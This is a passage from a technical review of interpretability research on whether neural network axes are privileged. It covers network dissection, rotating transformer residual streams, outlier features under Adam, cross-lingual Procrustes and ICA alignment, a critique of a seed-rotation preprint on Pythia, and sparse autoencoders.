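Bau and colleagues replaced such impressions with a count. They examined the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, in a version that had learned to recognise places. This layer has 256 units, and each unit computes a value at every location in the image, so its output is a coarse map. Bau and colleagues compared the maps with a collection of images that carry labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. The test has four steps for each unit:

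1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations in the whole collection.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the area above that level.
3. For each of 1,197 concepts, divide the area where the mark and the concept overlap by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. If the best of these ratios is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

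The layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector. The cut-off is stricter than it looks because the marked area is so small. If a concept fills 5% of the image area, about 42% of a unit's marked area has to fall on it for the unit to count as a detector. Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with human raters. For the units in this layer that people could interpret consistently, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels.

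They then multiplied the 256 values at each location by a random rotation and counted again. The number of concepts fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer held exactly the same information. They also rotated the layer only part of the way towards the random basis, and the count fell further as the rotation grew.

Bau and colleagues tested two hypotheses. The first is that interpretable concepts lie in most directions, so any set of axes would reveal about as many as the neurons do. The second is that training produces a special basis that lines up with concepts. Rotating the axes reduced the number of concepts found, which contradicts the first hypothesis and fits the second.

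However, a random rotation is a weak comparison. It would spoil any good basis, because each new axis mixes all 256 units in small amounts. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons' axes are much better than random ones, but not that they are the best. A rotation chosen by ICA might match more concepts than the neurons do. The count also depends on the list of labels, so a unit that detects something outside the list is not counted.

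### Whether two training runs choose the same axes

If a network's axes are meaningful, a second network trained from another seed might use the same ones. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so they have to be matched before the networks can be compared. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, recorded how every neuron in two networks responded to the same images and looked for the pairing with the highest average correlation. Each neuron gets one partner when the two layers have the same width, but can divide its weight among several when the widths differ. All neurons in a layer have the same total weight.

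Pairing each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other network is simpler than soft matching, but it inflates scores for wide networks. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, X's neurons are uncorrelated with Y's, and network Z has six neurons that copy all of theirs. Simple pairing gives Z a perfect score of 1 with both X and Y, even though X and Y score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5.

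Khosla and Williams then rotated the hidden states of one of the two networks by growing amounts, as Bau and colleagues had done. The matching score fell steadily as the rotation grew. If separate runs agreed only on the geometry of their hidden states, and the axes were arbitrary, rotation would not have changed the score on average. For two identical layers of uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the score is 1, but turning one layer by 45 degrees within separate pairs of neurons lowers it to 0.71. A Procrustes fit would not detect this change because it allows any rotation.

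The score fell in early and late layers of small image classifiers that differed only in seed. It also fell between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different sets of images. Khosla and Williams concluded that networks converge on similar but not identical axes. They added that most hidden units have no identifiable meaning, so a reproducible neuron may not be interpretable.

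Brown and colleagues also matched neurons between classifiers trained from different seeds, in networks up to 32 times the usual width, but they put more weight on the differences. They found that the match between neurons hardly changed with width. Earlier studies had found that the weights of two wide networks could often be averaged with little loss of accuracy after reordering the neurons, which suggested that wide networks converge on the same neurons. The better explanation is that wide networks tolerate noise, because averaging worked better in them even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks was untrained.

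More surprisingly, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths. This complicates Khosla and Williams's conclusion. Their baseline is a rotated copy of a trained network, so their result shows that the axes of trained networks agree more than expected by chance, but not that training produced the agreement. Some of it may exist before training starts.

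When Brown and colleagues froze rotated layers in the experiment from the first section, retraining could not repair the damage. This result and the weak match between seeds together mean that a network needs a suitable basis, but many bases will do. They also copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from a fresh random start. The neurons in later layers of the two networks then matched significantly better, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. Both architectures have a residual stream, which may carry the basis of the early blocks forward to the later ones.

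### Moving the preferred directions

These comparisons show that axes matter but do not isolate the cause. An obvious candidate is the activation function, because ReLU and similar functions act on each coordinate separately. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by making the function act along other directions. One small autoencoder for handwritten digits had a hidden layer of 24 neurons, but its activation function (tanh, which squashes large values) acted along 48 directions that did not match the neurons' axes.

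To find where the hidden states gathered, Bird turned a cone through a full circle in the plane spanned by two of these directions, measuring the share of hidden states inside it at each angle. The cone extended about 26 degrees to either side of its centre, which in 24 dimensions covers less than a billionth of all directions, so evenly spread hidden states would almost never fall inside it. Before training, very few did. After training, the share rose and fell as the cone turned, with peaks at the directions along which the function acted. The hidden states did not gather around the neurons' own axes.

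Bird measured the hidden states before the activation function acted on them, so the function could not have moved them directly, and training must have done so by changing the weights. To rule out other causes, Bird also avoided normalisation layers and used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike.

This is good evidence that an activation function can create preferred directions, but it comes from small autoencoders. The clustering was also uneven, as the share varied by about 90% of the dataset in some planes but barely changed in many others. Bird points out that clustering over a whole dataset suggests, but does not establish, that neurons stand for individual concepts.

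### Rotating a transformer exactly

No activation function acts on the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Each block reads the stream through one matrix and adds its result through another, so a rotation should cancel as it did in the two-layer linear network. The only complication is the normalisation before each block. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries:

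N(h) = h / √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)/d)

A rotation Q preserves the length of h, so the divisor stays the same and N(Qh) = QN(h). If a block reads through the matrix W, replacing W with WQᵀ gives

WQᵀN(Qh) = WQᵀQN(h) = WN(h)

and the block receives exactly what it received before. To complete the change, we multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and multiply the output layer by Qᵀ on the other side. *ARO* (2026) emphasises that every layer must share the same Q, because all the blocks add their results to one stream.

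RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, which interferes with rotation. For example, if h = (3, 4), RMSNorm divides it by 3.54 to give (0.85, 1.13). With gains of 2 and 1, the result is (1.70, 1.13), and rotating it 90 degrees anticlockwise gives (−1.13, 1.70). Rotating h first gives (−4, 3), which becomes (−2.26, 0.85) after normalisation and gains. The two results differ because the gains still apply to the original axes. Folding the gains into the next matrix before rotating solves this. If that matrix is W and the gains form the diagonal matrix G, the block can use WG in place of W, and the normalisation no longer needs gains.

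Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the hidden state's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), subtracting the mean commutes with a rotation only if the rotation preserves or reverses that direction. LayerNorm therefore treats one direction differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. But the all-ones direction makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, so subtracting the mean does not favor any coordinate.

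*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) also removed the obstacle of LayerNorm's mean subtraction. Because the residual stream is a sum, the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream can be changed so that every contribution already has zero mean. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm, and any rotation of the stream leaves the network's output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. The method fails for architectures that normalise a block's output with separate gains before adding it to the stream because, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows, no matrix comes between the gains and the stream to absorb them.

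*SliceGPT* shrinks models by rotating the residual stream onto its principal components and deleting the coordinates that vary least. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this removed up to 25% of the parameters while keeping 99% of the model's performance on a set of standard tasks.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a rotation to store hidden states in four bits per number. Four bits allow 16 levels. If one coordinate reaches 100 and the levels have to span −100 to 100, the levels are about 13 apart, and an ordinary value near 1 rounds to zero. QuaRot multiplies the hidden states by a randomised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size. In 4,096 dimensions, this turns a single entry of 100 into 4,096 entries of about 1.6 or −1.6. With this rotation, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its performance on the same kind of tasks with four-bit weights and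 hidden states.

### Outlier coordinates

QuaRot helps because some coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than others. Tim Dettmers had drawn attention to these outliers, which can be up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why the outliers line up with the coordinate axes. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and be spread over all the coordinates. In their 200-million-parameter model, whose stream had 1,280 dimensions, each coordinate would typically receive about 3% of the feature's length. Yet a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch.

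They also measured kurtosis, because it does not depend on a threshold. For each token, they treated the 1,280 entries of the hidden state as samples of a single variable. If features point in random directions, these entries should look roughly Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3 (an excess kurtosis of 0). Averaged over many tokens, the measured kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3, as expected.

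To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, so it treats every direction alike. The model performed just as well, and if anything its outliers were more extreme.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. But rotating the trained model changed its loss only slightly, by less than changing the random seed would.

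Rounding might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every block applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both trained as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. With the shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks computed in, while with separate rotations they nearly vanished there too. Outliers therefore seem to develop when many blocks work in the same coordinates and reinforce one another.

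Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. They reached this explanation by elimination, so another mechanism could still be responsible.

### How much of this is due to Adam

SGD moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the space of weights rotates the path of training. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square for each weight, and divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. If the gradient is steadily (10, 0.1), Adam takes steps roughly proportional to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (7.0, 7.1). Adam again steps in proportion to (1, 1), but in the original coordinates this is (1.41, 0), a different direction from before.

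Each weight that writes to the residual stream writes to a single coordinate, and Adam scales each weight's step separately, so it can treat the coordinates differently. Maes, Zhang and colleagues measured how much Adam relies on the usual axes in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024). They rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step, and rotated the step back. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a small GPT-2 and by 96% for a vision transformer, but had little effect on a convolutional network. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did not hurt training.

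Adam therefore benefits from the usual axes in transformers, but other axes can work better. GPT-2 trained faster when Maes and colleagues chose a rotation based on the structure of the gradients than it did with no rotation.

Training the same model with Adam and with SGD directly tests the 2023 hypothesis. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models in *From Attention to Activation*. They also built OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. In most of the runs below, they changed the softmax in attention. Ordinary softmax makes each attention head distribute a total weight of 1 over the available tokens, and heads tend to put that weight on the first token when no token is relevant. The modified version lets a head attend to nothing. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

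| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
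| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, a gain per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The first four rows support the view that Adam raises kurtosis. The model trained using SGD with momentum had kurtosis close to a Gaussian's and was better than the one trained with Adam, though it needed eight times as many steps. *S2D* (2026) cites another comparison with a similar result, in which excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with SGD.

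The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause. With OrthoAdam, restoring either the ordinary softmax or the separate gains brought the outliers back. The softmax mainly affects the first token. In 130-million-parameter models trained for longer, OrthoAdam alone lowered the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but that of the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. The gains are a more direct reason for the axes to differ, because each gain acts on one coordinate. But Adam also produced outliers without separate gains, both here and in the earlier experiment by Elhage and colleagues.

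He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also concluded that architecture and optimiser interact. They designed a block without the standard normalisation layers, and compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP, which runs AdamW in coordinates derived from the gradients. In models with 125 million parameters, their version of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1, was 61.4 with LayerNorm and AdamW. Removing the normalisation lowered it to 12.0, switching to SOAP lowered it to 5.1, and doing both lowered it to 1.2. None of these changes made the model worse. At 7 billion parameters, removing normalisation kept the measure below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design.

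Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and suspect that these coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature. *S2D* likewise describes their extreme size as mostly an artefact of optimisation. That may well be right, since models without outliers perform equally well. But a model trained with outliers may still use them, because its later layers have learned to process a residual stream that contains them.

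### What kurtosis measures in each case

These experiments measure kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token, which shows whether those coordinates differ in size. ICA instead measures it along one direction across many tokens to find directions that are only occasionally active.

Four artificial examples with 1,280 dimensions show how much the two can differ. In the table, a sparse feature is zero on 95% of tokens and has a Gaussian-distributed strength on the rest, as in the earlier ICA example.

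| Hidden states | Kurtosis across the coordinates of one token | Kurtosis of one coordinate across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian coordinates of variance one, except that the first varies around 20 instead of 0 | About 74 | 3 |
| One independent sparse feature on each coordinate | About 60 | 60 |
| The same sparse features after a random rotation | About 3 | About 3, but 60 along each feature |
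| Gaussian hidden states, 5% of them ten times longer | 3 | About 42 |

In the first row, one coordinate stands out on every token but carries almost no information about the token's identity. This resembles the outliers that Kaul and colleagues describe. ICA would not detect such a coordinate, because centring removes the offset and what remains is Gaussian.

The third row shows the reverse case. No coordinate stands out, but the features are as sparse as before, and ICA could recover them with enough data. A kurtosis of 3 across coordinates is therefore not evidence that a model lacks interpretable directions.

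The last row shows a problem for ICA, because every direction has high kurtosis across tokens but none is a feature. A few very long hidden states are enough to cause this, and they can occur in language models. In one of the GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, the largest entry was about seven times larger on the first token than on later ones. Leaving out the first token before fitting ICA is a sensible precaution.

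He and colleagues use a third definition. They compute the root mean square of each coordinate over many tokens, then take the kurtosis of these values without subtracting their mean. If we scale the hidden states so that the average squared entry is 1, this measure equals the average squared diagonal entry of the matrix C, where C is the average of hhᵀ over tokens. A rotation preserves the sum of all the squared entries in C, so it can raise the measure only by shrinking the off-diagonal entries. The measure is therefore highest when the off-diagonal entries are all zero. This happens along the axes that PCA finds when the mean is not subtracted from the data, which need not be the axes of any feature.

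An axis can thus be privileged in the statistics of the residual stream without being interpretable. QuaRot gives a practical example of the reverse, in which directions stay interpretable without lying along privileged axes. Its rotation removes the outliers, but it also rotates the feature directions along with the hidden states, so the kurtosis of each feature across tokens does not change.

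## Rotations between separately trained models, 2013 to 2026

If nothing fixes the axes of a residual stream, two training runs could learn the same features but store them in spaces that differ by a rotation. Researchers first encountered this possibility in word vectors, which give each word a fixed position in a space of a few hundred dimensions based on the words that tend to appear near it.

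### Mapping one language onto another

In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever plotted the English and Spanish word vectors for the numbers one to five and found nearly the same arrangement in both languages. They suggested that "a rotation and scaling" might relate the two languages' vectors, and based a translation method on this idea. From a list of word pairs, they learned the matrix W that minimises the sum of |Wxᵢ − zᵢ|², where xᵢ is the vector for a word and zᵢ is the vector for its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and found the word in the other language whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

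This method allows W to be any matrix. In 2015 Xing and colleagues required W to be orthogonal, which improved the translations. In 2018 Conneau, Lample and colleagues kept W orthogonal or nearly so, and learned it without any translation pairs by training it against a network that was trained to distinguish mapped vectors from the target language's own vectors.

With translation pairs, the best orthogonal map has an exact formula, known as the Procrustes solution. Put the source vectors in the rows of X and their translations in the same rows of Y. The error is

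|XW − Y|² = |X|² + |Y|² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The error is lowest when

W = UVᵀ

so Procrustes keeps the two rotations and discards the stretch. For example, suppose two words have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their translations have vectors (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Procrustes finds the 90-degree rotation, which translates the second word exactly but sends the first to (0, 1) instead of (0, 2). An unrestricted matrix would get both right.

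In a test on real word vectors, restricting the map to a rotation made almost no difference to translation accuracy. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used fastText vectors to translate words from English into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. The first choice was correct for 84.95% of words with Procrustes, which fits a rotation, and 84.72% with an unrestricted linear map.

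Neither a rotation nor a general linear map perfectly describes the relation between the word vectors of two languages. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reports separate linear maps for small neighbourhoods of words, such as the words close to "multivitamins". The maps differed more between neighbourhoods that were farther apart. Some of this difference may come from the fitting, because the words in one neighbourhood cover few directions and barely constrain the map in the others.

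### Matching axes instead of fitting a map

A good Procrustes fit shows that two spaces have a similar shape, but it doesn't identify which directions are features. ICA can test for shared features, because if two languages mix the same independent, non-Gaussian features, running ICA on each language separately should return the same axes, up to order and sign. In 300 dimensions, the researcher then only has to choose a partner and a sign for each axis, whereas fitting a general rotation means setting 44,850 free angles.

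Yamagiwa and colleagues ran FastICA separately on 50,000 word vectors in each of seven languages: English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They used translations to correlate axes across languages, and paired the axes that correlated best. English and Spanish axes correlated strongly with their partners and hardly at all with other axes. The clearest matches included axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals.

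PCA axes matched far less well. This is expected if many directions have similar variances, because a small difference between two corpora can then rotate the axes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues used the same procedure to match word vectors to hidden states from the language model BERT, and to five image models through the names of ImageNet classes. One of the image models, a version of ViT-Base, was trained on images paired with text, so its similarity to the word vectors is unsurprising. The axes of ResMLP and Swin also corresponded to those of the word vectors, though the researchers matched these two models to ViT-Base first and to the word vectors only through it.

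These comparisons rely heavily on plots of the top few words or images for each axis. Translation is a stricter test because it uses every axis for every word. The table gives the share of words whose first-choice translation was correct, averaged over the five target languages.

| Method | What has to be found across languages | Original vectors | Randomly distorted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Any linear map | 84.7% | 55.3% |
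| Procrustes | A rotation | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | A pairing of axes | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | A pairing of axes | 0.9% | 0.6% |

With 50,000 words to choose from, 19.5% is far above chance, so the ICA axes carry over between languages. But ICA's performance was comparable only to that of Procrustes on distorted vectors, so Yamagiwa and colleagues overstate it when they call it comparable to that of the supervised methods. On the original vectors, the fitted rotation was right more than four times as often as ICA, so much of what the languages share is lost when ICA sets the axes for each language separately.

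For the last column, they multiplied each language's vectors by its own random matrix, which rotated and stretched the space. Procrustes cannot undo a stretch. ICA was almost unaffected because whitening and the search for a rotation together undo both changes. Least squares can also account for the distortion, so its lower score must come from the final search for the nearest word, which used distorted distances.

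ICA scored 43.3% on MUSE, a second collection of fastText vectors, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues had already aligned across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute this score to the alignment, but that can't be the reason if the alignment was a linear map, because linear maps don't change ICA's result. Random distortion left the score at 43.3%. Some other difference between the collections, such as the training text, is a more likely explanation.

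The components are also not fully independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) examines the average product of two components' squares. This average is 1 for independent components with variance one, and the paper uses pairs with higher values to group related components.

### Whether anyone can read the components

The usual test of a component's meaning is to add an intruder to its top words and see whether it stands out. "Hamster" is easy to spot among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os". Yamagiwa and colleagues automated this with a score that is higher when the top words are close together and the intruder is far from them. ICA scored 1.57, against 1.26 for varimax, 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for whitening with no further rotation. A few ICA components were also enough to represent each word. "Ferrari", for example, had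 high values on an axis for cars and another for Italian things.

In *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2022) concluded that only some components represent semantic features. In a later version, *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), they gave the intruder test to large language models and judged the components to be mostly semantic. Most components were also close to binary and meaningful at only one end. The product of two components was high for words that had both features.

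The intruder test checks only whether a component's top words belong together, so it can't detect what the component leaves out. The earlier "animals other than dogs" component would pass easily, with words like "cat" and "horse" at the top.

### Translating between text encoders

Text encoders turn a whole passage into one vector. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues translated vectors from one encoder to another. Their system, vec2vec, has an adapter for each encoder and a shared translator that maps all the vectors into a common space. They trained it on vectors from both encoders, without any information about which vectors came from the same passage.

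They trained and tested it on passages from a dataset called Natural Questions, in batches of 8,192. For one translation into the space of an encoder called GTR, the results were:

| Method | Average cosine with the correct vector | Correct first choice | Average rank of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

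Optimal transport, which pairs the points in two clouds so that the total distance between paired points is smallest, almost never found the right passage despite a cosine of 0.70. The cosine was probably high because all the vectors in such a space point partly in the same direction, which raises the cosine between any two of them. So a high average cosine alone is weak evidence of a match.

vec2vec could work only because the clouds have a distinctive, non-Gaussian shape, which ICA also relies on. The result does not show that the map is a rotation, however, since a trained translator can learn much more complicated maps. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) takes up the same task with linear transformations. Text encoders are also a favourable case, because developers often train them contrastively, and under idealised assumptions contrastive learning recovers the latents up to a rotation.

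Some comparisons don't fit a map between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports how often two models agree on an input's ten nearest neighbours, a measure that rotation doesn't change. Agreement was usually higher for sparse autoencoder codes than for the original vectors, especially between models of different modalities, but the codes agreed less than the original vectors did between some multimodal image models.

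### Nine copies of one language model

The boldest claim about rotations inside language models comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Nobody else has replicated it. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. Pythia-70m is a small language model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The copies are probably those released by van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who trained models from nine new seeds at each of five sizes.

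The main experiment had four steps, which McCann repeated at seven positions in the residual stream:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of the first seed.
2. Run the other seeds on the same text and apply the first seed's autoencoder to their hidden states.
3. Use Procrustes to find the rotation R that brings each seed's states closest to the first seed's.
4. Apply the autoencoder again, this time to the rotated states.

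The metric was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean hidden state. Without rotation, the average across seeds fell as low as −2.11 and was negative in every internal layer after the second block. Rotation raised the average to between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann concluded that the models learn the same features in randomly rotated spaces, and supported this with further measurements:

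| Measurement | Result on Pythia-70m |
|---|---|
| Average cosine between an atom and its best match in another seed's dictionary, intermediate layers | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Average correlation between the activity of the same feature in two seeds, before rotation | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| The same correlation after rotation | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Average distance of R from the identity matrix | 31.99, against 32.00 for a uniformly random rotation |

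### Why the atoms should not match

The first and last rows of the table contradict each other. If a rotation R relates two models, an atom d in the first model's dictionary corresponds to Rd in the second's. For a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between d and Rd typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. Each dictionary had 4,096 atoms, and the best match among that many random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.16. An average of 0.91 or more is therefore impossible if each dictionary contains its own model's features.

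McCann explains the matching atoms by saying that the decoders agree while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. But an autoencoder reads from and writes to the same space, so a rotation should affect both the encoder and the decoder.

A shared random initialization would explain the numbers better. Sparse autoencoders start with random atoms, so if the training script used the same random numbers for every model, all the dictionaries started with identical atoms, and brief training could have barely moved them. The training set had only 65,536 tokens for 4,096 atoms, or 16 tokens per atom. A large enough set of random atoms can still reconstruct hidden states fairly well, because the encoder can learn to combine them.

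The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, which would explain most of the matches, but McCann does not state how they were initialised. This guess is easy to check. If it is right, an atom in one dictionary should usually match the atom with the same index in the next, and retraining the autoencoders, each from its own random weights, should make most of the matches disappear.

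Results from other dictionaries make the guess more plausible. EleutherAI trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same Pythia model and found that they shared 53% of their atoms. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports 1.1% to 3.9% for different seeds on the same model, and 50% to 80% for autoencoders trained on a model and a lightly pruned copy of it, apparently with the same seed. These studies counted atoms as shared only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and their autoencoders differed from McCann's. Even so, it would be strange if dictionaries from two separately trained models agreed better than two dictionaries from one model.

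The recovery after rotation avoids this problem because it uses only one autoencoder, but it may still be weak evidence about features. In a smaller experiment with bracket-matching transformers, McCann fed the autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states. The autoencoder explained between 0.94 and 0.98 of the variance, although the noise contained no sparse features. It explained between 0.976 and 0.990 for real states from another seed after rotation. A rotation that only lined up the two covariances could therefore produce most of the recovery.

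The correlations in feature activity are better evidence, since they compare individual features on the same tokens. They rose clearly after rotation, so the models share some structure that a rotation can align. But only 15% to 51% of features, depending on the position in the network, reached a correlation of 0.5. McCann calls what the rotation misses a small residual, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

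The preprint also claims that the rotation transfers steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. The Pythia experiment tested only unrotated vectors. These changed the outputs of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's, measured by KL divergence. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence is never negative, so it can show that a vector disrupts a model but not that its effect has reversed. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the work, presents the benefit of rotating the vectors as a prediction.

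### How random the rotation is

The distance between R and the identity matrix depends only on the trace of R:

|R − I|² = 2d − 2 tr R

The trace of a uniformly random rotation averages zero and usually falls within one or two of zero. The average distance for Pythia implies a trace of about 0.3, which is consistent with a random rotation. The bracket-matching transformers fit less well. For copies with separate random starts, McCann reports distances of 10.80 to 11.25 and counts them as matching the predicted 11.31 to within 5%. These distances correspond to traces between 0.7 and 5.7, and a uniformly random rotation would almost never have a trace of 5.7. All these transformers receive the same six fixed coordinates for a token's position, which may explain the poorer fit.

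Procrustes always returns a rotation. Given two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise, it would return a uniformly random one, so a random-looking R is not in itself evidence that two models are related.

If two separately trained models are related by a rotation, we would expect that rotation to be random under an optimiser that treated all directions alike. The initial weights favour no direction in the residual stream, and rotating the stream leaves the network's function unchanged. But Adam does not treat all directions alike, and it tends to produce outliers along the coordinate axes, so a completely random rotation between two models trained with Adam would be surprising.

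However, the two tests behind the claim of uniformity would probably miss shared axes. Adam's bias is towards the axes as a group, not any particular one, so an outlier might appear on coordinate 17 in one seed and coordinate 301 in another. R would then have an entry close to 1 or −1 linking the two, but off the diagonal, where it does not affect the trace. Even if R only shuffled the 512 coordinates, one would stay in place on average, and the distance from the identity would be about 31.97. The second test, which compares the eigenvalues of R with those of simulated random rotations, has the same weakness because the eigenvalues of a random shuffle are also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

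McCann measured the distance from R to the nearest shuffle, which was 29.6. This rules out a pure shuffle but not a few shared axes. If the shuffle could not flip signs, a uniformly random rotation should be at least 29.8 away on average, and about six shared axes would be enough to explain the gap between 29.8 and 29.6. If it could flip signs, 29.6 is roughly the distance expected by chance.

Checking the largest entries of R would show whether two seeds share an outlier axis. In a uniformly random rotation of 512 dimensions, the largest of the 262,144 entries should be about 0.2 in absolute value, so even one shared axis would stand out.

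A comparison within one training run suggests that the orientation is set early. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann fitted a rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia seed, at one layer, and found a distance of 16.81 from the identity. That implies an average diagonal entry of 0.72, so the axes had turned much less than they differ between seeds. The rotation raised explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73, well below the 0.91 that the autoencoder achieved on the states it was trained for. McCann calls this single comparison the most dubious part of the work.

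## Sparse autoencoders on language models, with ICA as a baseline, 2015 to 2025

The sparse autoencoders that McCann compared come from a line of work that began with word vectors. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted word vectors into sparse codes over an overcomplete dictionary. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate a word's senses. The single vector for "tie", for example, combines its uses for clothing, knots and drawn matches. If that vector is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per sense, a sparse code can recover the senses. ICA split "Ferrari" into parts similarly, but in 300 dimensions it has only 300 axes for the whole vocabulary.

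In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun moved from word vectors to transformers. They learned one dictionary for the hidden states of all the layers, then interpreted its atoms by hand from the tokens that activated each one most strongly. This was Olshausen's 1996 method applied to text instead of photographs. Their work did not establish that a network ever needs more features than dimensions, and the best evidence for that came from networks small enough to check.

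### Toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks of 2022 an input x with n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a bias. The loss is the squared error of each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. A second network without a ReLU serves as a comparison.

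In the network without ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms. One falls as the network represents more features. The other grows with the squared inner product between any two feature directions, so it penalises features that are not perpendicular. The penalty is always large enough that a linear network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, much like PCA.

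ReLU changes this, as the smallest case shows. Suppose a network has only one number, h, to store two equally important features. It can store only the first, h = x₁, or both in opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂. If it stores both and only the second feature is active, with strength 1, then h = −1. The network reads the two features as h and −h, which are −1 and 1, and ReLU turns these into the correct values, 0 and 1. This method fails only when both features are active. For example, it returns strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 as 0.3 and 0.

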